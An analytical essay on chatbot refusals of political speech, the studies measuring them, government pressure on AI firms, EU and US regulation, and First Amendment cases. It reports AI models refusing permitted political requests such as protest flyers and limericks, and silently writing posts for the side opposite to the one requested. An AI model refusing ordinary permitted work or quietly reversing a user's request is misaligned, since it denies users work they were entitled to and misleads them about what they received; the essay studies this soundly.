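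The order of second to fifth place means little, because only 1.6 points out of 66 separate them. The think tank also wrote the questions, set their weights and filled in the answers, although it invited the companies to comment. The low ranking of the two Chinese models is much better supported. They were the only models to refuse requests for arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs.

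Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors compare three companies' results with those from 2024. Anthropic's share of answered prompts rose from 36 to 73 per cent, Google's from 46 to 91 and OpenAI's from 71 to 80. The second set of prompts was larger and covered more subjects, which could easily explain OpenAI's nine-point rise but can hardly explain why Anthropic's Claude went from writing none of 18 posts to writing 23 of 40.

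The policies improved much less. None of the seven companies with rules on disinformation both defined it and named the harm the ban is meant to prevent, and only Mistral listed the groups its hate speech rules protect. Refusals fell sharply while the rules stayed vague. Mistral got no points for commitment to free speech, yet its model answered 95 per cent of the prompts. This weakens the part of Mchangama's argument that treats vague policies as a cause of refusals. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues reply that without firm, public rules a company can become more restrictive at any time without telling anyone. That is a fair reason to want better policies, but it is about what companies may do later.

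### Arguing a view and writing a post for it

Six of the eight models gave arguments more readily than they wrote posts. The exceptions were Grok 4, which always did both, and DeepSeek's model, which did both about equally often. The authors suggest that companies are more sensitive to requests that look like advocacy. A list of arguments reports what other people think, while a post is ready to publish in the user's name, and someone running a propaganda campaign could request thousands. In their 2024 study, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accepted that a company might refuse posts to limit polarisation on social media, but objected that this restricts users' autonomy and shuts out people whose views are widely shared.

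The difference matters for Mchangama's appeal to the right to receive information. In the 2025 test, all six American and European models gave the arguments for every position the team asked about, including the case against transgender athletes' participation and the case for the laboratory leak. Some models withheld only help with writing a post. By late 2025, then, there was little evidence left that Western chatbots kept people from learning about controversial views on these subjects.

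A model can also answer a request without doing what the user asked. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University examine this problem in a chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They distinguish hard moderation, an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which shapes an answer without blocking it. Their main example of soft moderation is a model that argues for a position when the user asked for the case against it.

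To avoid choosing the subjects by hand, Greene and Shapiro drew 50 headlines at random from 30 American news sources in June 2025 and used AI models to turn them into 264 yes-or-no questions. They then asked four models (GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) to answer each question both ways and write a social media post for each side. They used GPT-4o to classify which side each text took.

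No model refused a request. The direct answers nearly always took the side requested, but the posts often did not. When Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22 per cent of the time, Grok 6 per cent and Gemini 3 per cent. For example, when asked for a post against preserving 1.1 billion dollars of US funding for public broadcasting, Gemini called the funding a "taxpayer handout", but DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture".

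GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human coders only 89 per cent of the time and was also grading its own work. But it judged only 3 or 4 per cent of the direct "no" answers to be on the wrong side, so misjudgement probably explains little of the 22 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether the reversals were moderation at all. Some fit a political explanation, as when DeepSeek would not write that China was destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with materials for missile fuel, but others do not. GPT-4o reversed a post claiming that drug arrests in Bali would affect tourism, a subject on which OpenAI is unlikely to have a policy. It also reversed four of the five posts that were supposed to argue against free speech. The instructions were complicated. The models had to find the arguments for a "no" and turn them into a post that neither answered nor repeated the question,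 so a model could have argued the wrong side by mistake. Either way, the user gets a reversed post with no notice that the model has changed the request.

The two chapters also count differently. Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors treated an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, so their figures mix hard moderation with the most obvious kind of soft moderation. They counted an answer as acceptable if it did what the user asked and added counterarguments. This fits the advice Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt gave companies in an April 2024 article for The Conversation, to add context or opposing facts instead of refusing. But an answer like Pi's, with more rebuttal than argument, also counts as acceptable under this rule, and the published rates do not show how many other answers were like it.

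### Flyers against kings and presidents

In July 2026, the Oversight Board published the largest of these studies, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It examined whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish their critics. The Board, which has no connection to Mchangama, is a panel of experts that rules on disputes over what Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through an independent trust, and Meta's own model was among those tested.

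The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In March 2026, it sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about each place's leaders and institutions. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 usable responses. Two of the seven kinds of request were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of these for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones.

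Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests wherever the target was. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30 per cent of those about restrictive ones. The figures were 1 and 30 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 and 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Saudi Arabia's crown prince. It once replied that it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

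The Oversight Board found no gap in how often models declined to give an opinion on a government, which was 41 per cent of the time for both groups of countries. The models also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, and most of those answers included reasoning that mentioned risk.

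This suggests that the models may have refused because a flyer could endanger the user, not because they censor criticism. The Board sent its requests from Australia and argues that models carry foreign speech laws into free countries, so that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China. But the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. "There is a protest in Thailand" gave good reason to assume that someone would hand out the flyer there, where insulting the king can mean prison. A limerick involves less of that danger, and the models refused limericks less often. A test in which the protest takes place in Brisbane would show whether the models refuse because of the danger to the user or because the flyer criticizes the king.

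Taiwan also fits poorly with the idea that local law drives the refusals. It protects speech strongly, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Political sensitivity seems a better explanation there. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which might be the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate study by scholars at American universities, who questioned chatbots in several languages and found that American models can absorb government influence from non-English training data.

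The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, with a margin of error from 2.75 to 27.

### What the refusal rates leave out

The 41 per cent in early 2024, 25 per cent in April 2025 and roughly 17 per cent implied by the October 2025 figures do not establish a trend, because the prompts and the selection of models changed between the first test and the third. The team also switched from free chatbots on the companies' websites in 2024 to the connections that developers use in 2025, although a check with 12 prompts per model found no significant difference between the two routes in 2025. The Oversight Board's figures do not belong in the series, because its requests were about governments and leaders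 and its main result compares countries. Llama 4 looks very open in the think tank's test but noticeably selective in the Board's.

A chatbot that answers every question may still give inaccurate or slanted answers. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Refusal rates also reveal little about slant, because a slanted answer still counts as an answer. Greene and Shapiro recall that in 2025, after a change to its instructions, Grok began to promote claims of "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked about them.

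The models have changed as well. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. SecureBio's tests of newer models cover biology, not politics. Calvet-Bademunt's EU chapter for the 2026 edition of the think tank's report is about law rather than how models answer. Legal Theory Blog introduced the chapter in December in *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026).

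Continuous measurement would suit the subject better than occasional reports. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, by Dai, Lurie and colleagues, describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues and can detect unannounced changes in company policy. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* profiles a pseudonymous developer who runs a similar public project, SpeechMap. In one update, SpeechMap reported that Mistral had overtaken xAI as the most permissive company. In the same update, mainly to save money, it replaced the model that grades the answers with Grok 4.1 Fast, which is made by xAI, one of the companies it ranks.

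## 2025 and 2026: government pressure on chatbots, and whether their answers are protected speech

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a company restricted its chatbot by choice or because an official pressured it. Mchangama wrote about such pressure in a late 2025 essay for the online magazine Persuasion. The essay opens with a Senate hearing attended by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Google's model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist, and a Google executive explained that such models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false information. "Well, then you need to shut it down," Blackburn said. The next day, Google disabled consumer access to Gemma.

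This kind of pressure is known as "jawboning", which Senate testimony from the Hoover Institution (2025) defines as an attempt to persuade or pressure "by the force of one's position of authority". An official who jawbones needs no statute and gives no formal reasons, so a user who loses access has no decision to appeal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Whether pressure counts as coercion depends partly on how much power the official has. A single senator cannot fine Google but can help write laws that would cost it a great deal of money.

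Gemma's withdrawal is not a clear case of censorship, because the stories were false and the First Amendment protects defamation much less than opinion. The activist, Robby Starbuck, had already sued Google, which is the remedy the law provides. Google also had its own reason to withdraw Gemma, which it said was never meant to answer consumers' factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers. The timing suggests that Blackburn's demand hastened the withdrawal but doesn't prove it. Mchangama's objection is stronger as an argument about proportionality, because shutting down a model removes every lawful answer along with the false ones. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, took a narrower approach to abuse linked to Grok. According to a Swissinfo article listed by The Future of Free Speech, she lodged a formal complaint, which left the decision to a legal process.

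### Warnings, court orders and state control

In October 2025, shortly before a national election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral were "unreliable and clearly biased" when they gave voting advice. Mchangama writes that the chatbots tilted towards parties of the far left and far right. The authority suggested that the advice might breach the EU's AI Act and sent its findings to the European Commission, which enforces the relevant rules, but it did not ban anything.

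Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, object that Europeans get voting advice from partisan newspapers and talk shows. They ask why a chatbot should be more neutral, and how a regulator could measure neutrality impartially. The comparison works if a user asks a chatbot for its opinion, but less well if she lists her own views and asks which party shares them, because a wrong match is an error.

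In the United States, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, targeted AI companies in 2025 because some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes his claim that such answers "may very well violate Missouri law". In India, Gemini told a user in February 2024 that some experts had described policies of Prime Minister Narendra Modi as fascist. A junior minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. The government then advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped that requirement about two weeks later.

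In July 2025, a Turkish court went further and partially blocked access to Grok over content it considered insulting to President Erdogan, to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and to religious values. Unlike a senator's remark, a court order is binding and can be challenged. It can still fail the Article 19 test, since the UN committee that interprets the treaty says heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism.

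Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe Chinese rules that require AI systems to build in censorship before anyone asks a question, under political oversight. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) warn that China is exporting this model. Restrictions can also cross borders without a policy of exporting them, which the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* describes as possible "censorship-by-proxy".

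### "Systemic risk" in Europe and "neutral" AI in America

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's main criticism of the EU concerns its rules on systemic risk. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that are specific to those models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The two authors argue that almost any divisive speech could count as harm to society. A voluntary code of practice is meant to clarify the providers' duty, but it mentions "radicalising" and "hateful" content, which they think could cover legitimate opinions on immigration, Gaza or gender identity.

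They take their evidence from the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms, which imposes similar duties and has been in force longer. Officials threatened to close platforms during riots in France, treated disinformation about Gaza as illegal content, and threatened X over Elon Musk's 2024 interview with Trump. These were threats, and the last one had little effect. X broadcast the interview, and the Commission said the commissioner responsible had not cleared his letter with its president. The episodes show that officials will use a vague law as leverage, but they don't show that the law itself forced anyone to delete lawful speech.

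The code is also narrower in practice than the essay suggests. It requires companies to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation comes close to political opinion. The essay's better argument is that a less liberal government could later inherit the same vague wording and decide what it means.

The Trump administration attacks "woke AI" and wants models that are "neutral" and "truth-seeking". An executive order of July 2025 set those requirements for the models that federal agencies buy. A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but such a large customer can influence a product everyone uses. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt reject the American demand, like the Dutch one, because officials would decide which political answers are balanced. By objecting to both, Mchangama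 avoids, at least in this case, what he calls Milton's curse.

Their remedy is again open-source AI, here as part of a market with many competing models. Google could stop consumers from using Gemma on its own website, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. But openness alone does not produce free expression. The two lowest-ranked models in the think tank's 2025 test, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, were both free to download. Somebody has to adapt such models, as the American company Perplexity did in early 2025 when it retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that China censors. Most people, though, will use whatever comes with their phone or search engine.

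### Ranking the laws

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked six jurisdictions in October 2025 by how well their laws and public policies protect speech made with AI.

| Rank | Jurisdiction | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 93.8% | Strong First Amendment protection, but a patchwork of state laws on matters such as political deepfakes |
| 2 | European Union | 91.3% | Strong guarantees of rights, but broad hate speech rules and poorly defined systemic risk |
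| 3 | Brazil | 85.8% | Strong constitutional protection, but a pending AI bill with vague definitions |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation law that also reaches AI content |
| 5 | India | 58.5% | No dedicated AI law, with a danger of over-removal and selective enforcement |
| 6 | China | 12.0% | Ideological requirements and censorship in advance |

The EU scores within three points of the United States, which is surprising given how heavily Mchangama criticises the EU. The ranking also leaves out much of what worries him in the Persuasion essay, because it is based on laws and policies. Blackburn applied pressure without using either, and a country can rank first even if its politicians pressure companies in private or at hearings.

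Calvet-Bademunt writes in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (2026) that the think tank's 2025 and 2026 reports cover 12 countries and regions. The think tank found that governments often control AI through existing rules, such as laws on national security or anti-state propaganda, instead of new AI laws. That finding makes the AI Act look less central to the problem. Even if the EU deleted the Act's systemic-risk provisions, as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt would like, governments elsewhere would keep the powers they already use. But parts of the AI Act began to take effect in 2026, as Legal Theory Blog notes, so there is little experience yet of how the EU will enforce it.

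### Listeners and editors

The argument that American law protects a chatbot's answers has two parts, the first of which concerns the listener. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not tell a man alone in his house what to read or watch. The Court added in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) that even people with criminal convictions may generally use social media. Neither ruling depended on who had produced the material. Barthold concludes that restricting AI's answers restricts the citizen who wants to read them, whatever one thinks of AI companies.

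The second part is about the company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that compiling and curating other people's speech is itself expression. In its *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), The Future of Free Speech argues that AI developers use the same kind of judgement when they "select training materials, shape model behavior, and set output policies".

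If the argument succeeds, the government may not punish an answer merely because it is false, since the First Amendment has no general exception for falsehood. The government also may not order a company to give balanced answers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

The editing comparison is weaker than the argument about listeners. A newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, but nobody at Google chose to accuse Blackburn of anything. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool. A hallucination doesn't look like editing in the way a firm's written rule against election predictions does, so Gemma is a poor test case for the right Mchangama wants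 to defend.

Judges have barely begun to rule on the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the claim. In May 2025, the judge let most of the suit proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to George Mason University (2026), the court later refused to allow an early appeal on the issue. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that the companies settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on it.

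FIRE, which filed a brief in the case, warned that if courts leave AI outside the First Amendment, officials could dictate its answers. That slightly overstates the danger, because a judge could treat a companion chatbot that encourages a child's suicide as a defective product and still strike down a law dictating what chatbots say about the president. Barthold replies that a book is a product too. But a book does not respond to a suicidal child, and the law can require care in a conversation without taking a political side.

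### Humans, machines and liability

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said in July 2025 that "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," after Grok had insulted Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk (quoted in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible*, 2025). Mchangama's position does not require rights for machines. He told the news agency AFP, in comments republished by The Future of Free Speech, that "even if bots don't have free speech rights", governments should not have a free hand to suppress synthetic speech. He preferred rules that make clear whether someone is dealing with a person or AI. RealClearBooks' link to his Persuasion essay, headlined *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too* (2025), therefore goes further than his argument needs to.

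In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches strategy at the University of Bath, makes an argument that is harder to answer. He accuses AI companies of changing their legal position to suit each lawsuit. They call a chatbot a tool when they want the immunity that American law gives websites for their users' posts, and call its output speech when they want First Amendment protection. He prefers the approach of a Munich court, which ruled in June 2026 that Google could be liable for false claims in its AI summaries. The court reasoned that search results point to other people's pages, while a summary is Google's own statement. Google can still appeal.

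Liability and free speech are less opposed than Bhardwaj suggests. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights and still pay damages for libel. The think tank's comparison with editors helps him, because a company that claims an editor's rights over an answer will struggle to argue that the answer is somebody else's. The problem is how much care the law should require. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, told Index on Censorship that answers depend so heavily on the user's questions that it is hard to hold an engineer responsible. If courts made companies pay for every error, the cheapest way to avoid damages would be to refuse any question about a living person.

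### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. An executive order had directed the agency to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies when state law leads developers to alter a model's output, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) identifies Colorado's AI act as the main target.

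The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive customers if it steers a model's answers in a way they would not reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. A company may be able to avoid the charge by truthfully describing what its model is meant to do.

The think tank rejects this theory in comments signed by its senior legal fellow, Ashkhen Kazaryan. It says the FTC may punish concrete, checkable lies in advertising, but a company that makes a general boast about accuracy while warning of errors has not promised a model without any point of view. It argues that the agency would have to rule on contested political questions to decide whether an answer served an "ideological objective". The statement would not be binding, but Kazaryan predicts that companies would adjust their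 models to please whichever administration is in power. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, also urge the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

Kazaryan is right about ideology, but the FTC's concern about secrecy overlaps with Mchangama's. He and Jules White complained in 2024 that users could not see a chatbot's limits. If a company advertises that it never filters political answers but filters them anyway, a regulator can prove the claim false without deciding who is right about politics. A statement limited to such cases would avoid most of the think tank's objections.

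The FTC closed its consultation on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no later step, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

### Defending companies and criticising them

The Future of Free Speech told the FTC that companies have a right to shape their models' answers, nine months after marking those companies down for how they did it. The two positions are compatible because one concerns law and the other concerns culture. A newspaper may lawfully print only one party's views, and readers may still call it a bad newspaper. Similarly, Mchangama asks the state to leave companies alone and asks the companies to be more open.

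But the distinction also protects companies that hide political material from their users, as in *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), one of the precedents in the filing. Advocates of democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for hiding their writings from users in the United States. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit, ruling that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice of results. By that reasoning, DeepSeek is allowed to withhold information about Tiananmen from American users. Their right to receive information doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the government.

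The think tank gives companies points for transparency about how they train and test their models, but a law requiring that transparency might violate the same right against compelled speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain categories of content. This leaves Mchangama with criticism, competition and rankings as his main tools against private restrictions, and these are weakest where a few companies dominate.

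It can also be hard to tell a change in culture from a response to government pressure. The think tank welcomed the fall in refusals by 2025 as progress by the companies. But it ran its larger test in August and September of that year, just after the White House issued its order on neutral AI. Some companies may have loosened their models because users complained and others because they wanted government contracts, and the test results would look the same in either case.

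### Sexual images and companions for children

Early in 2026, Grok produced sexualised fake images of real people without their consent, and Musk accused the British government of trying to curb free speech when it responded. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact replied in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) that the case was "entirely about public safety and the protection of fundamental personal freedoms". Mchangama has little reason to disagree, since non-consensual sexual images are among the few things he wants guardrails to stop. The scandal is more awkward for his organisation's ranking, which had put Grok 4 first three months earlier. The ranking was based on a test that rewarded answers to political prompts and did not examine images.

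Companion chatbots for minors are a harder case because their conversations are often lawful speech. In 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using AI companions. The House passed a wider package on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. To keep children out, a company has to check adults' ages as well. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the GUARD Act "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks", in a Reason article that The Future of Free Speech also lists. In 2025, the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, but a general chatbot also answers questions about homework, religion and politics. Age checks limited to companion services would burden far less reading than checks on every chatbot.

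### The 2026 book

Mchangama's book with Kosseff, *The Future of Free Speech*, appeared in April 2026. According to its announcement (The Future of Free Speech, 2026), the book treats AI as a "dual threat" because authoritarian governments can use it for surveillance and censorship, while governments and companies in democracies can restrict in advance what it produces. The publisher's summary (Mchangama and Kosseff, 2026) adds that AI systems already remove speech at a scale and speed that no earlier censor could match. The argument therefore covers both censorship by AI and censorship of AI, and a rule against vague guardrails on chatbots would not stop automated filters from deleting people's posts.

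The authors' remedies include transparency, decentralisation and counterspeech, which means answering bad speech with better speech. Counterspeech suits a viral deepfake, which opponents can see and rebut. But Hall points out that a companion chatbot gives its advice in someone's bedroom, with nobody else there to disagree.

The book places AI within a global "free speech recession". Figures in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) support the idea of a decline. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on their freedoms, found that internet freedom had fallen for the sixteenth year in a row and that only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries it rates as free. But the most serious changes were in Iran, which imposed the longest national shutdown the group has recorded, and in Russia. Those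 are poor evidence for the book's more distinctive claim that democracies are undermining themselves with rules on hate speech and disinformation. The United States kept its "free" rating but has lost ground over the years, partly through surveillance of online activists and prosecutions of journalists, which are older methods than AI regulation. The judgement of decline also depends on the starting point, since the book's first part describes a century in which speech rights expanded dramatically.
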